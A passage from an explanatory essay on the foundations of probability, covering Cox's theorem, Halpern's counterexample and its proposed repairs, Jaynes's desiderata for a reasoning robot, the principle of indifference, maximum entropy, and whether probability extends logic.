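- C: he, or whoever told him, really had seen the Ark.

We can judge whether A and B are both true by first judging A, then judging B on the assumption that A is true. Cox therefore assumed that the probability of "A and B" depends only on two numbers, the probability of A on the evidence and the probability of B on the evidence together with A.

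In symbols, let (A|H) be a number that measures how much assent the evidence H entitles A to. We have not yet chosen a scale, and know only that a higher number means more assent. The axioms then state that there are two functions, S and F, such that

(not A|H) = S[(A|H)]

(A and B|H) = F[(A|H), (B|A and H)].

The probability of "A and B" can't be worked out from the separate probabilities of A and B alone. Heads and tails are equally probable on a single coin toss, so "heads and heads" would have to be as probable as "heads and tails", which is impossible. In *Constructing a logic of plausible inference* (2003), a guide to Cox's argument, the computer scientist Kevin Van Horn goes through the possible combinations of inputs and eliminates all but four. Cox's pair is the simplest, and the other three add further inputs to it. Van Horn admits that there is no completely compelling reason to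 prefer Cox's pair to the others.

### The rule for "and"

Cox did not assume that F is multiplication. He derived this from the fact that it does not matter how we group statements joined by "and". Let x be the probability that Maundeville was writing from recollection, y the probability that his memory was sound if he was, and z the probability that someone had really seen the Ark if both of those things are true. We can combine B with C first, and then add A, to get F(x, F(y, z)). Or we can combine A with B first, and then add C, to get F(F(x, y), z). Both are the probability of the same statement on the same evidence, so

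F(x, F(y, z)) = F(F(x, y), z).

Mathematicians call a function with this property associative. Multiplication and addition are associative, but averaging is not. For 0.8, 0.5 and 0.5, averaging the last two first gives 0.5, and averaging that with 0.8 gives 0.65. Averaging the first two gives 0.65, and averaging that with the last gives 0.575. If F were an average, Maundeville's credibility would depend on which two numbers we combined first.

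Cox then solved the equation with calculus. He assumed that F is smooth and defined G as the ratio F₂/F₁, where F₁ and F₂ are the rates at which F changes with its first and second inputs.

1. Differentiate the equation with respect to x and with respect to y, and divide one result by the other. This gives G(x, F(y, z)) × F₁(y, z) = G(x, y).
2. Multiply both sides by G(y, z) to get G(x, F(y, z)) × F₂(y, z) = G(x, y) × G(y, z).
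3. Differentiate the equation in step 1 with respect to z, and the one in step 2 with respect to y. The left sides come out the same. The right side of the first is 0, because z does not appear in G(x, y), so G(x, y) × G(y, z) cannot change with y.
4. This is possible only if G(u, v) is a constant times K(u)/K(v), for some function K of one variable.
5. Put this back into the equations and integrate. The result is that, for some function w and some constant k,

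k × w(F(y, z)) = w(y) × w(z).

So F is multiplication, once we have replaced each number by its w-value. Since w only changes the scale, Cox adopted the w-values as his measure of assent, and from here on (A|H) stands for the new numbers. To find k, we can join a statement to itself. "A and A" means the same as A, so k × (A|H) = (A|H) × (A|A and H), and k must equal (A|A and H), the number for a statement that the evidence already includes. In other words, k is the number for certainty. Someone who speaks of "three chances in ten" is using k = 10, and someone who speaks of percentages is using k = 100. With k = 1, we get the product rule:

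(A and B|H) = (A|H) × (B|A and H).

If each of the three things we need to believe about Maundeville were 80% probable, given the ones before it, his story would be about 51% probable (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8).

### The rule for "not"

Denying a proposition twice gives the original proposition, so S(S(x)) = x. Many functions have this property, including 1 − x and (1 − x)/(1 + x). Cox used the product rule to choose among them.

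Suppose we roll a die. Let a be the probability of a six and b the probability of an even number. We can work out the probability of an even number that is not a six in two ways.

- Start with "even". Every six is even, so the product rule makes the probability of a six, given an even number, a/b. The probability of "even and not six" is then b × S(a/b).
- Start with "not six". Its probability is S(a), and that of "odd" is S(b). Every odd number is a number other than six, so the probability of "odd", given "not six", is S(b)/S(a). The probability of "not six and even" is then S(a) × S(S(b)/S(a)).

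The two answers have to agree:

b × S(a/b) = S(a) × S(S(b)/S(a)).

Cox had an equivalent equation in a slightly different form. With S(x) = 1 − x, a = 1/6 and b = 1/2, both sides equal 1/3. With S(x) = (1 − x)/(1 + x) and the same a and b, the left side is 0.25 and the right side about 0.26, so this function fails. By assuming that S is smooth too, Cox proved that the solutions all have the form

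xʳ + S(x)ʳ = 1,

where r is a constant that the axioms leave open. Setting r to 1 makes the probabilities of A and not-A add up to 1.

We can now derive the sum rule from what we have. The product rule gives (A and B|H) + (A and not B|H) = (A|H), because the probabilities of B and not-B, given A and H, add up to 1. And "A or B" is false only when A and B are both false, so

(A or B|H) = 1 − (not A and not B|H)

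= 1 − [(not A|H) − (not A and B|H)]

= (A|H) + (not A and B|H)

= (A|H) + (B|H) − (A and B|H).

If A and B cannot both be true, the last term is 0, which leaves the sum rule. Cox did not assume that probabilities add, but derived it from the meanings of "and", "or" and "not", his two axioms and a choice of scale. De Finetti got addition from the prices of tickets, and von Mises got it from counting cases.

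### How much of this is a choice of scale?

Suppose we replace every probability p by p². A six on a fair die now gets 1/36 instead of 1/6, and "not six" gets 25/36 instead of 5/6. The product rule still works. An even number gets 1/4, a six given an even number gets 1/9, and 1/4 × 1/9 = 1/36. But 1/36 and 25/36 add up to 26/36, not 1. Their square roots, 1/6 and 5/6, still add up to 1, which is Cox's equation with r = 1/2.

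Other scales change both rules. Bookmakers often use odds, which divide the probability that something happens by the probability that it does not.

| Scale | Six | Not six | "And" combines x and y into | "Not" turns x into |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability p | 1/6 | 5/6 | xy | 1 − x |
| Square of p | 1/36 | 25/36 | xy | (1 − √x)² |
| Odds | 1/5 | 5 | xy/(1 + x + y) | 1/x |
| Natural logarithm of p | −1.79 | −0.18 | x + y | ln(1 − eˣ) |

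All four rows contain the same information and put statements in the same order, from least to most probable. Odds have the simplest rule for "not" but an awkward one for "and". Logarithms turn the product rule into a sum, and Cox said this choice was allowed but less convenient. He compared it to how physicists go from the probability of a physical state to its entropy.

Cox thought that measurement is always partly imposed on what we measure. We can describe the steepness of a staircase by its angle or by the ratio of each step's height to its width, and the stairs are equally steep either way. He was looking for principles that hold on every scale, as Carnot's principle does in the theory of heat. Carnot's principle is that the greatest possible efficiency of a heat engine depends only on the temperatures between which it works. Between 27 °C and 127 °C the limit is about 25%, whichever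 temperature scale we use. The formula is simpler in Kelvin, 1 − 300/400, because in Celsius we have to add 273 to each temperature.

So Cox's axioms imply that there is a scale on which probabilities both add up to 1 and multiply, though they don't add up to 1 on every scale. Once the product rule holds, Van Horn finds this scale by taking the number that a statement and its denial share when they are equally plausible, and choosing the power r that turns it into 1/2. On the squared scale, a fair coin gets 1/4 for heads and 1/4 for tails, so r is 1/2. In the discussion of Ramsey's theorem, this same pair, 0.25 and 0.25, fitted one person's choices as well as 0.5 and 0.5 did. Cox openly treated the choice between such pairs as a convention.

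Some ways of reasoning are not probability on another scale. In 1990 the computer scientists Didier Dubois and Henri Prade gave the example of treating a conjunction as exactly as plausible as its less plausible part, so that F(x, y) is the smaller of x and y. Two unrelated statements with the same plausibility are then as plausible together as either is alone. Multiplying a probability between 0 and 1 by itself always gives a smaller number, so no rescaling can turn this rule into multiplication. The rule satisfies both of Cox's axioms, with S(x) = 1 − x. Only the assumption that F is smooth, which looked like a technical convenience when we solved the equation, excludes this serious alternative to probability.

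### Halpern's twelve points

In a 1996 conference paper, the computer scientist Joseph Halpern showed that smoothness is not enough. The full version, *A Counterexample to Theorems of Cox and Fine* (1999), describes a world with twelve possible states. Each state has a weight, and a statement is a set of states. The number for one statement given another is usually an ordinary ratio of weights, but when the evidence leaves open all three states in one particular group, Halpern moves a tiny amount δ of weight from the first to the second.

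The twelve states fall into four groups of three. In the table, "pair" means the first two states of a group. The units of the weights differ from group to group, which does not affect the ratios.

| Weights | Pair, given the group | First state, given the pair | First state, given the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 2, 6 | 5/11 | 3/5 | 3/11 |
| 5, 6, 8 | 11/19 | 5/11 | 5/19 |
| 3, 8, 8 | 11/19 | 3/11 | 3/19 |
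| 3, 2, 14 | 5/19 | 3/5 | (3 − δ)/19 |

By Cox's second axiom, F must combine the two middle numbers of each row into the last one. Now use the table to combine 11/19, 5/11 and 3/5:

- if we combine the last two first, the top row gives 3/11, and the third row then combines 11/19 with 3/11 to give 3/19;
- if we combine the first two first, the second row gives 5/19, and the bottom row then combines 5/19 with 3/5 to give (3 − δ)/19.

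The answers differ, so F is not associative. No rescaling can therefore turn Halpern's numbers into probabilities, because F would then be rescaled multiplication, which is associative. Yet the numbers satisfy both axioms, with S(x) = 1 − x, and even the sum rule. Halpern also proved that we can choose an F that fits all the numbers, is as smooth as we like, and increases with each input.

The mistake is in the step from grouping to associativity. That step needs a single chain of statements with the probabilities x, y and z. Halpern's world contains 11/19 followed by 5/11, and 5/11 followed by 3/5, but no chain with all three in a row, so grouping places no condition on F for these three numbers. A finite world contains only finitely many chains, so it leaves F unconstrained almost everywhere.

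I think the numbers are still unreasonable. In the bottom row, the pair has 5/19 and the first state has 3/5 of the pair, so the first state should have 3/19. If someone used these numbers as betting prices, the conditional bets described earlier would guarantee them a loss. The Dutch book argument applies to each product separately, so it rules out this error, while Cox's axioms require only that the same two inputs always give the same output.

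Halpern had supposed that Cox overlooked the problem. Snow (1998), in *On the Correctness and Reasonableness of Cox's Theorem for Finite Domains*, pointed out that Cox had not, since the 1946 paper explicitly requires the associativity equation to hold for arbitrary x, y and z. In a message to a mailing list in May 1999, Halpern wrote that he was embarrassed to admit Snow was right. Three days later, in a message headed *counterexample to cox* (1999), Snow called the affair a "false counterexample incident".

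Snow was right about what Cox had assumed, but this did not settle whether Cox was entitled to assume it. Halpern observed in *Cox's Theorem Revisited* that if F is smooth and associative everywhere, then F is multiplication on some scale, even without the second axiom. The assumption therefore already contains most of what Cox set out to prove. The reason for assuming associativity, that grouping does not matter, applies only to numbers that belong to actual statements.

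### What would rescue the theorem?

Halpern described several ways to repair the proof. The most direct is to assume that F is associative everywhere and that the two equations for S hold for all numbers. This works even in a finite world, but Halpern found the longer equation for S hard to accept as a natural requirement.

The mathematician Jeff Paris repaired the argument another way in a rigorous 1994 proof. He assumed that for any three numbers between 0 and 1 there is a chain of statements whose probabilities come as close to them as we like. The grouping argument then covers practically every case, and continuity covers the rest. This assumption requires infinitely many statements.

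We could supply them by adding coins. A few tosses provide events with probabilities such as 3/8 or 11/16, and with enough tosses we can come as close as we like to any probability. The coins have nothing to do with the original question and adding them seems harmless, but it would rule out Halpern's example. If the larger world obeyed the axioms with the same continuous F, it would contain chains as close as we like to 11/19, 5/11 and 3/5, so F would have to be associative there, and we know it is not. Halpern also proposed requiring a single F and a single S for all worlds, so that 1/2 means the same strength of belief everywhere. Each world can then be finite, as long as there are enough worlds.

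Van Horn defended a requirement of this last kind. He argued that we want a logic for all subjects, like ordinary logic, and would have made little progress in mathematics if every new topic had needed its own rules. He also distinguished the statements from the information we have about them. For example, we might know only that a point lies somewhere on the edge of a right-angled triangle. The statement that it lies on the upright side is plausible if the triangle is very tall and narrow, and implausible if it is low and wide. As the shape varies, the plausibility can take any value in between. So even a finite list of statements can produce infinitely many plausibility values, because there are infinitely many things we might know.

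Van Horn therefore assumed that the possible plausibilities are dense, meaning that another one always lies between any two numbers in the range. He also assumed that any three of them can occur together in a chain, in some state of information. This let him weaken Cox's smoothness assumptions, so that F only has to be continuous and strictly increasing, and S only has to be nonincreasing. He reached Cox's conclusion that some rescaling turns the plausibilities into probabilities.

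Halpern's remaining objection was that all these repairs rule out a notion of belief with only finitely many grades. Suppose there were five: impossible, unlikely, even, likely and certain. Such a scale may describe people's thinking better than a continuous one does, but it fits poorly with the idea that two uncertain statements are less plausible together than either is alone. If two unrelated statements are both unlikely, their conjunction must be less plausible than "unlikely". The only grade below that is "impossible", which is wrong because both statements could be true. Someone who wants five grades has to give up strict increase, as Dubois and Prade's rule does, or limit how many unrelated statements they consider at once. I find the first option coherent but unattractive, because it makes Maundeville's story as believable as its weakest part, however many other doubtful parts it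 has.

In *New Axioms for Rigorous Bayesian Probability* (2009), the mathematician Maurice Dupré and the physicist Frank Tipler took a different approach that needs neither density nor continuity. They assigned a "plausible value" to any unknown number, such as tomorrow's temperature, and not only to statements. A statement counts as a number that is 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false. Their main axiom is that multiplying an unknown number by a constant and adding another constant changes its plausible value in the same way. For example, if the plausible value of the temperature is 10 °C, it must also be 50 °F.

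The rule for "not" follows at once. The number for not-A is 1 minus the number for A, so its plausible value is 1 minus that of A. The product rule takes only a little longer. Suppose that X is an unknown number with plausible value r, given that B is true. Let XB be the number that equals X if B is true and 0 if B is false. Dupré and Tipler's version of Cox's second axiom is that, once we have fixed B and the evidence, the plausible value of XB depends only on r. We can therefore replace X by any other number with plausible value r, including the constant r itself. But the plausible value of r × B is r times that of B. If X stands for a statement A, this gives

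(A and B|H) = (A|B and H) × (B|H).

The argument also shows why the axioms do not allow Halpern's value of (3 − δ)/19. Given the pair in the bottom row, the first state has the value 3/5, the same as the constant 3/5, and replacing one by the other gives 3/5 × 5/19 = 3/19.

Dupré and Tipler call their proof trivial and consider this a great advantage. The proof is easy because their rescaling axiom already contains much of what Cox derived from the rules of logic. The axiom fixes the scale, which Cox treated as a convention. It rules out squared probabilities, for example, because the squares of 1/6 and 5/6 do not add up to 1. It also makes a plausible value behave like de Finetti's fair price, which stays fair when we change the currency, and Dupré and Tipler say they are combining Cox with de Finetti. Someone who accepts that uncertain quantities have a best estimate will probably accept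 the axiom, but it does not explain why partial assent should behave like a price.

The median, the middle value of an unknown quantity, also satisfies the rescaling axiom and converts correctly from Celsius to Fahrenheit, but Cox's second axiom rules it out. Suppose that B has probability 0.6 and that, if B is true, X is 1 with probability 0.6 and otherwise 0. Given B, the median of X is 1, the same as the median of the constant 1. But XB equals 1 with probability only 0.36, so its median is 0, while 1 × B equals 1 with probability 0.6, so its median is 1. The median of XB therefore depends on more than the median of X given B.

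With these repairs, Cox's result is a valid theorem, but it needs stronger premises than his two axioms. Halpern did not think his counterexample was a reason to abandon probability, which has many other justifications. The theorem is a good answer to the suspicion that Bayesians have borrowed rules that only apply to dice and populations. Anyone who wants to reason about testimony by different rules has to reject one of the premises, and critics most often reject the premise that a single number can express our uncertainty about a statement. Unlike the Dutch book argument, Cox's argument does not depend on money or preferences. But it also doesn't show that people who reject the premises will lose anything, so the only reason it gives them to accept the premises is that they are common sense.

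### What the evidence entitles us to

The axioms only relate the numbers to one another and include no condition about entitlement. Like Ramsey's theory, the theorem doesn't determine the starting numbers, so Cox needed a further account of how evidence fixes them.

Cox thought that evidence fixes a probability precisely in only a few cases. The probability of a statement is 1 if the evidence implies it and 0 if the evidence contradicts it. If the evidence implies that exactly one of W alternatives is true, and bears equally on all of them, each has probability 1/W. This is a restricted version of the principle of indifference, which Ramsey rejected. Cox showed that it is absurd to give probability 1/2 to every statement we know nothing about, as some writers had done. If every statement had probability 1/2 on no evidence, the product rule would make the probability of "A and B" equal to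 both 1/2 × (B|A) and 1/2 × (A|B), so (B|A) and (A|B) would always be equal. It would then be certain that an animal is a dog, because it is certain that a dog is an animal.

Cox concluded that a probability is undefined when there is no evidence or only irrelevant evidence. For example, the fact that Australian Aboriginal people use dingoes as hunting dogs is irrelevant to whether there will be thunderstorms in the Shenandoah Valley tonight. Evidence determines exact probabilities mostly in games of chance, where we shuffle the cards and shake the dice so that the evidence favours no outcome.

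Elsewhere, Cox compared estimating a probability to measuring a trail of smoke. If there are 40 children in a playground, anyone who counts 37 has made a mistake. A trail of smoke has no exact length, but we can still sensibly call it two or three miles long. The rules of probability also work on rough judgments. Suppose a candidate for office has at least three rivals who are more likely to be nominated, and would have at most an even chance of election if nominated. The candidate's chance of nomination is less than 1/4, because the probabilities of four mutually exclusive outcomes cannot add up to more than 1. The chance of being both nominated and elected is therefore less than 1/4 × 1/2 = 1/8.

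This suggests a limited answer to the dispute between the two doctors. If all they know is that the patient was picked at random from 10,000 people, 100 of them ill, then they have no reason to favor any one of the 10,000 over another. The probability of illness before the test is therefore 1%, and the doctor who starts from 50% has made a mistake. But if they also know that the patient is sixty and has a persistent cough, and have no statistics for such people, the evidence no longer determines an exact number. On Cox's view, the doctors could then give somewhat different figures without either having miscounted.

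## What does Jaynes's plausibility add?

Cox left the two doctors some room to disagree when the evidence does not fix an exact number. Jaynes wanted to remove that room. In his unfinished textbook, *Probability Theory*, Jaynes (1995) treated the rules of probability as an extension of ordinary logic to questions we lack the information to settle. He took the product and sum rules from Cox's theorem and added a requirement that the same information should always lead to the same numbers, along with methods for finding those numbers.

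### The robot

Jaynes began with a policeman who hears a burglar alarm at night and sees a masked man climb out of a jeweller's broken window with a bag of jewels. The policeman decides at once that the man is a thief. This does not follow logically, since the man might be the shop's owner, coming home from a masquerade party and rescuing his stock after a passing truck threw a stone through the window. The reasoning is still good, and Jaynes wanted to know why.

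A simpler case shows how the rules of probability handle such reasoning. Rain by ten o'clock requires clouds beforehand, so clouds at 9:45 make rain more plausible without proving that it will come. Since rain guarantees clouds, Bayes' theorem reduces to

P(rain | clouds) = P(rain) / P(clouds).

If rain has probability 20% and clouds 50%, seeing clouds raises the probability of rain to 40%. If clouds were rarer, at 25%, it would rise to 80%. Likewise, the policeman's evidence is strong because scenes like that are very rare unless someone is robbing a shop. If he saw such a scene every night and the man always turned out to be innocent, he would soon ignore it.

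To avoid arguments about how human brains work, Jaynes imagined designing a robot that reasons about statements, and asked what we would want from it. He called his requirements "desiderata" instead of axioms because they are goals, not statements that something is true.

1. The robot represents degrees of plausibility by real numbers, with larger numbers for greater plausibility.
2. Its reasoning agrees with common sense. For example, if new information makes A more plausible and leaves the plausibility of B given A unchanged, "A and B" must not become less plausible.
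3. It reasons consistently. If it can reach a conclusion in several ways, they must all give the same result. It must use all the relevant evidence it has. And it must give equal plausibilities in equivalent states of knowledge.

Jaynes defended the first requirement by arguing that the robot has to store each plausibility as some physical quantity, such as a voltage. But a robot could also store two voltages for a statement, a lower and an upper estimate, so this doesn't show that one number is enough. Jaynes admitted that human attitudes have more than one dimension. If you heard that your mother-in-law had wrecked your new car, you would do more than judge how plausible it was. The robot judges only plausibility, and only for statements that are definitely true or false. It can consider whether Beethoven and Berlioz ever met, but not whether Beethoven's music is of a more sustained quality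 than Berlioz's.

### Plausibility and its scale

Jaynes followed Cox in deriving the product and sum rules, and used the word "plausibility" instead of "probability" until he had them. Plausibilities rank statements, and any numerical scale that preserves the ranking can represent them. A probability is a plausibility measured on the one scale where the rules take their usual simple form.

Like Cox, Jaynes treated the choice of scale as a convention. He said that the data determine the probability, while the plausibility can be any increasing function of that probability. After that he no longer used plausibilities.

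Even if the scale is a convention, a probability of 15% places a statement in the order of plausibility by comparing it with standard cases, and that comparison would hold on any scale. A 15% probability that the patient is ill means that the illness is as plausible as drawing a black ball from a well-shaken urn in which 15 of the 100 balls are black.

### Same information, same number

Jaynes used the last part of the third desideratum to get the first numerical values. Suppose that a prize is in box A, B or C, that the robot has the same information about each box, and that we swap the labels on A and B.

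- Only the names have changed, so the robot must give each physical box the same probability as before. The box now labelled A therefore gets the number that B had.
- The information treats A and B alike, so the new problem reads exactly like the old one. The robot's state of knowledge about "box A" is the same in both, so "box A" must keep the number it had.

Both can hold only if A and B had the same number to begin with. The same goes for C, so each box gets 1/3. In general, each of n alternatives gets 1/n, and if M of the N balls in an urn are black, the probability of drawing a black one is M/N. Cox had accepted this restricted principle of indifference, but Jaynes gave a reason for it. A robot that assigned the boxes 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 would give different answers to the same question.

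This requirement separates Jaynes from de Finetti, who let people start from any coherent probabilities they liked. Jaynes agreed that a probability is "subjective", meaning that it describes a state of knowledge and not something we could measure in an experiment. But he said the knowledge was that of the robot, "or anyone else who is given the same information" and reasons by the same desiderata. He had once thought his views were close to de Finetti's, and was surprised to find that they shared little more than a loose philosophical agreement.

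On this view, the doctors who started from 1% and 50% could both be right if they had different information, but with the same information, at least one made a mistake. The same news can even make people disagree more. When a company announces that its drug is safe, someone who trusts the company becomes more confident that it is, while someone who has seen the company make such announcements mainly when there is trouble becomes less confident.

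Real doctors never have exactly the same information, though, and none could write down everything they know. Jaynes conceded that turning complicated information into numbers was an open-ended problem, and one of the most important for research. So his requirement implies that there is a correct number for the sixty-year-old patient with a cough, but it gives no method for finding it.

### The cube factory

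The principle of indifference requires a list of alternatives, and a continuous quantity does not come with one. Ramsey had made this complaint about the spectrum. The mathematician Joseph Bertrand raised a similar problem in 1889 about chords drawn at random in a circle, and the philosopher Bas van Fraassen later gave a simpler version. A factory makes cubes with sides of up to 1 foot. How probable is it that the next cube has a side of at most half a foot?

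- If we spread the probability evenly over the possible lengths, the answer is 1/2.
- If we spread it evenly over the area of a face, the answer is 1/4, because a half-foot side gives a face of 1/4 of a square foot.
- If we spread it evenly over the volume, the answer is 1/8.

All three describe the same cubes, and we seem to have no reason to prefer one to the others.

In his reply to Bertrand, Jaynes generalised the relabelling argument. He asked which changes to a problem leave our information the same, and required that they leave the probabilities the same too. Mathematicians call a set of such changes a transformation group. Bertrand's problem doesn't specify the circle's exact position, so moving the circle slightly should not change the probabilities, and only one of the three usual answers meets this requirement.

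For cubes, the natural change is one of units. Suppose that we know nothing about how big the cubes are, and that one person measures them in inches and another in centimetres. They are in the same state of knowledge, so they must use the same function f(L) for the probability per unit of length near a side of L. A thin slice of width w around L inches is also a slice of width cw around cL centimetres, where c is 2.54. Its probability is the same either way:

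f(L) × w = f(cL) × cw, so f(L) = c × f(cL).

If we require this for every possible unit and set L to 1, we get f(c) = f(1)/c. So f(L) is proportional to 1/L, which gives equal probabilities to intervals whose endpoints have the same ratio. For example, a side between 1 and 2 is as probable as one between 2 and 4. The table applies this to a factory whose cubes have sides between 1 and 4 cm, and gives the probability that the side is at most 2 cm.

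| Quantity | Range | Value when the side is 2 cm | Even spread | 1/L rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Side | 1 to 4 cm | 2 cm | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Face | 1 to 16 cm² | 4 cm² | 1/5 | 1/2 |
| Volume | 1 to 64 cm³ | 8 cm³ | 1/9 | 1/2 |

The 1/L rule gives the same answer whichever quantity we use, but it does not work for the original factory, where the sides can be as small as we like. The rule would give equal probabilities to the ranges from 1/2 to 1 foot, 1/4 to 1/2, 1/8 to 1/4 and so on, and infinitely many equal probabilities cannot add up to 1. If we set a smallest side length, the answer depends on it. The probability that a side is at most half a foot is about 90% if the smallest length is a thousandth of a foot and 95% if it is a millionth.

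We also have to decide which changes leave our information the same. If moving the zero of the ruler made no difference, we would have to spread the probability evenly over length, which conflicts with the 1/L rule. Lengths have a natural zero, so it seems better to assume that changing the units makes no difference. But someone who knows that no cube is bigger than a foot already knows something about the cubes' scale. Jaynes admitted that he did not see how to apply his method to some problems, such as von Mises's puzzle about wine and water mixed in unknown proportions. The method replaces the question of which quantity to spread evenly with the question of which changes don't matter. The second question is often easier, but the method doesn't answer it.

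### A die that averages 4.5

Sometimes our information is not symmetrical but still leaves many possibilities open. The Predictive Science Lab's *The Principle of Maximum Entropy for Discrete Random Variables* reproduces a problem that Jaynes posed in lectures at Brandeis University in 1962. Someone has thrown a die many times and tells us only that the average was 4.5, not the 3.5 expected from a fair die. What probability should we give each face on the next throw?

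Many sets of probabilities have an average of 4.5. We could give 1/2 to the four and 1/2 to the five, but then we would be ruling out the other faces for no reason. Jaynes's rule is to choose the set with the greatest entropy, which is a measure of uncertainty that he took from the mathematician Claude Shannon:

H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + … + p₆ ln p₆).

Entropy is 0 if one face is certain, about 0.69 for the four-or-five choice and about 1.79 if all six faces are equally probable.

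To find the maximum, take three neighbouring faces, say 2, 3 and 4. Move a tiny amount of probability away from the 3, half of it to the 2 and half to the 4. This changes neither the total nor the average. If the entropy is already as large as possible, neither this shift nor the opposite one can increase it, and calculus then gives

p₃² = p₂ × p₄.

The same holds for any three neighbours, so each face's probability is a fixed multiple of the one before. We can find by trial and error that a multiple of about 1.45 makes the average 4.5, as in the worked example *Maximum entropy*.

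| Face | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.054 | 0.079 | 0.114 | 0.165 | 0.240 | 0.348 |

The entropy is now about 1.61. One argument for the rule is based on counting sequences. Roughly 10³⁰⁰ sequences of a thousand throws are half fours and half fives, while more than 10⁶⁹⁰ have proportions close to those in the table. So if we know only the average, nearly all the sequences that could have produced it have roughly the table's proportions.

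Jaynes considered maximum entropy the safest tool when we know little beyond the raw data. It needs a list of possible outcomes, but no theory of how the die works. He accepted that a method assuming such a theory will probably do better if the theory is true, and worse if it is false.

The counting argument doesn't quite answer Jaynes's question, though. It treats every sequence of throws as equally probable to begin with, and anyone who believes that must give each face probability 1/6 on the next throw, whatever the earlier throws averaged. *The zen of maxent as a generalization of bayes updates* notes that Jaynes's own book contains a "poorly informed robot" that gives every sequence the same probability and so learns nothing from experience. The table describes a throw picked at random from those already made. To apply it to the next throw, we have to assume that the next throw will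 resemble the earlier ones.

The number of throws should matter too. Two throws of a fair die average 4.5 one time in nine, so after two throws we would have little reason to suspect the die. After a million throws with the same average, we would be sure it was loaded. Maximum entropy gives the same six probabilities in both cases.

Friedman and Shimony argued in the *Journal of Statistical Physics* that the method conflicts with the rules of probability. If the die's average is 4.5, the method gives "1 or 6" a probability of 0.40 and "3 or 4" a probability of 0.28. The two figures are the same if the average is 2.5, and "1 or 6" is more probable than "3 or 4" for every average except 3.5. Before learning the average, the robot gives each pair 1/3. But by the sum and product rules, its present probability for a pair must be the mean of the probabilities it might have after learning the average,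 weighted by how probable each average is. This is impossible here unless the robot is already certain that the average will be 3.5.

A defender can reply that the average is part of how we set up the problem, not an event with its own probability. That is reasonable for some problems in physics, but less convincing when someone has calculated the average from actual throws.

### The mind projection fallacy

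Jaynes thought that many mistakes about probability came from confusing what we know with what exists. He compared two similar English sentences, "The room is noisy" and "There is noise in the room". To him, the first reports the speaker's perception, while the second says that something physically exists. He used the term "mind projection fallacy" for treating our own thoughts and sensations as realities in nature.

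In one of his examples, the only two witnesses to an event contradict each other, and then both die. One of them must have given false testimony, but nobody can now find out which. The event is settled, and only our information about it is incomplete. Similarly, the 15% in the medical example reflects incomplete information about the patient, who is either ill or well. A doctor who had seen a conclusive scan would give a different number.

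Jaynes (1990), in *Probability Theory as Logic*, used the fallacy to argue that probabilities need not correspond to physical influences or "propensities". Clouds at 9:45 make rain at ten more probable, and rain at ten would make it certain that there had been clouds at 9:45. The rain cannot have caused the earlier clouds, but inferring the clouds from the rain is still valid.

Jaynes was right that we cannot infer a physical chance just from our own uncertainty, but this does not show that physical chances do not exist. If physicists knew everything about a radium atom and could still give only a probability that it will decay today, their uncertainty would not come from missing information. Jaynes suspected that some information was always missing, but calling the alternative a fallacy does not prove this.

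### Is probability the only extension of logic?

Jaynes claimed that the rules of probability are the only consistent rules for reasoning of any kind from incomplete information. They contain ordinary deduction as a special case. If A implies B, then "A and B" is equivalent to A, so P(B|A) = P(A and B)/P(A) = 1. Uniqueness is harder to defend, because Jaynes relied on Cox's theorem, which needs stronger assumptions than Cox's two axioms.

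Van Horn (2017), in *From Propositional Logic to Plausible Reasoning*, started from different assumptions. He did not assume that plausibilities are numbers, that we can always compare two of them, or that there are functions for "and" and "not". He required only that plausible reasoning keep four features of propositional logic, the logic of "and", "or" and "not":

1. Rewording a statement or the information in a logically equivalent way changes nothing.
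2. Introducing a new symbol as an abbreviation does not affect statements that do not use it.
3. Adding information about an unrelated subject changes nothing.
4. If our information implies that B is true whenever A is, but not the reverse, then A is strictly less plausible than B.

Suppose we know only that at least one of Smith and Jones came to a party, and we want the plausibility that Smith came. There are three cases: both came, only Smith did, or only Jones did. The second requirement lets us rewrite everything using one symbol for each case and drop the original symbols. We then know only that exactly one of three statements is true, and "Smith came" means that the true one is among a particular two. So the plausibility can depend only on the numbers 2 and 3.

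The third requirement lets us add an unrelated fact with two possible cases. This turns 2 out of 3 into 4 out of 6 without changing the plausibility, so only the ratio matters. The fourth requirement makes 5 out of 6 more plausible than 4 out of 6, so a larger fraction always means a higher plausibility. Van Horn concluded that the probability of a statement must be the number of cases where both it and the information are true, divided by the number where the information is true. For Smith, that is 2/3. The product and sum rules follow from counting cases.

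The theorem supports Jaynes on two points. It doesn't assume that plausibilities are numbers, and it fixes their values as well as the rules, so two people with exactly the same information must agree. A commenter on *Bayesian probability theory as extended logic*, the online post in which Van Horn announced the result, objected that the fourth requirement gives a nonzero probability to everything logically possible. Van Horn answered that if the information does not rule a case out, we have no basis for giving it probability 0.

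The philosopher Rudolf Carnap had rejected this way of counting because it seemed to make learning impossible. If every combination of black and non-black ravens counts equally, the next raven is black with probability 1/2 however many black ones we have seen. Van Horn replied that this happens because we haven't told the robot that ravens have anything in common. If we add that ravens are black at some unknown rate, and list the possible rates and the hidden cases that produce each one, counting gives a probability of about 11/12 that the next raven is black after ten black ones.

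The answer therefore depends on which cases the information distinguishes. Suppose we add that Smith, if he came, wore either a red tie or a blue one. There are now five cases, two where both came, two where only Smith did and one where only Jones did, so the probability that Smith came rises to 4/5. The third requirement does not prevent this, because the new information mentions Smith. But hardly anyone would take a remark about ties as evidence that Smith came. We can add information to bring the number back down, but we are then choosing it to fit a probability we already had in mind. The theorem shows that probabilities are unique once we have written down everything we know in the right form, but choosing that form raises much the same problem as the cubes.

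### Which logic does it extend?

In *Probability theory does not extend logic*, published on Meaningness, David Chapman argued that Jaynes had overstated his claim in another way, because Cox's theorem covers only propositional logic. Propositional logic treats each statement as a unit with no parts. It cannot show that Socrates is mortal because all men are mortal and Socrates is a man, since it treats these as three unrelated statements. By "logic", modern logicians normally mean predicate logic, which can talk about objects, the relations between them, and "all" and "some". According to Chapman, nobody has a general theory that freely combines probability with the rest of predicate logic.

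Jaynes had dismissed the matter under the heading "Nitpicking". He thought that the symbols of predicate logic only abbreviated phrases like "for all" and "there is a", and that plain English would do. This misses the question, which is whether the theorem covers reasoning with those phrases. Van Horn agreed with Chapman that probability theory does not extend predicate logic, and proposed using predicate logic to build the models to which we then apply probabilities.

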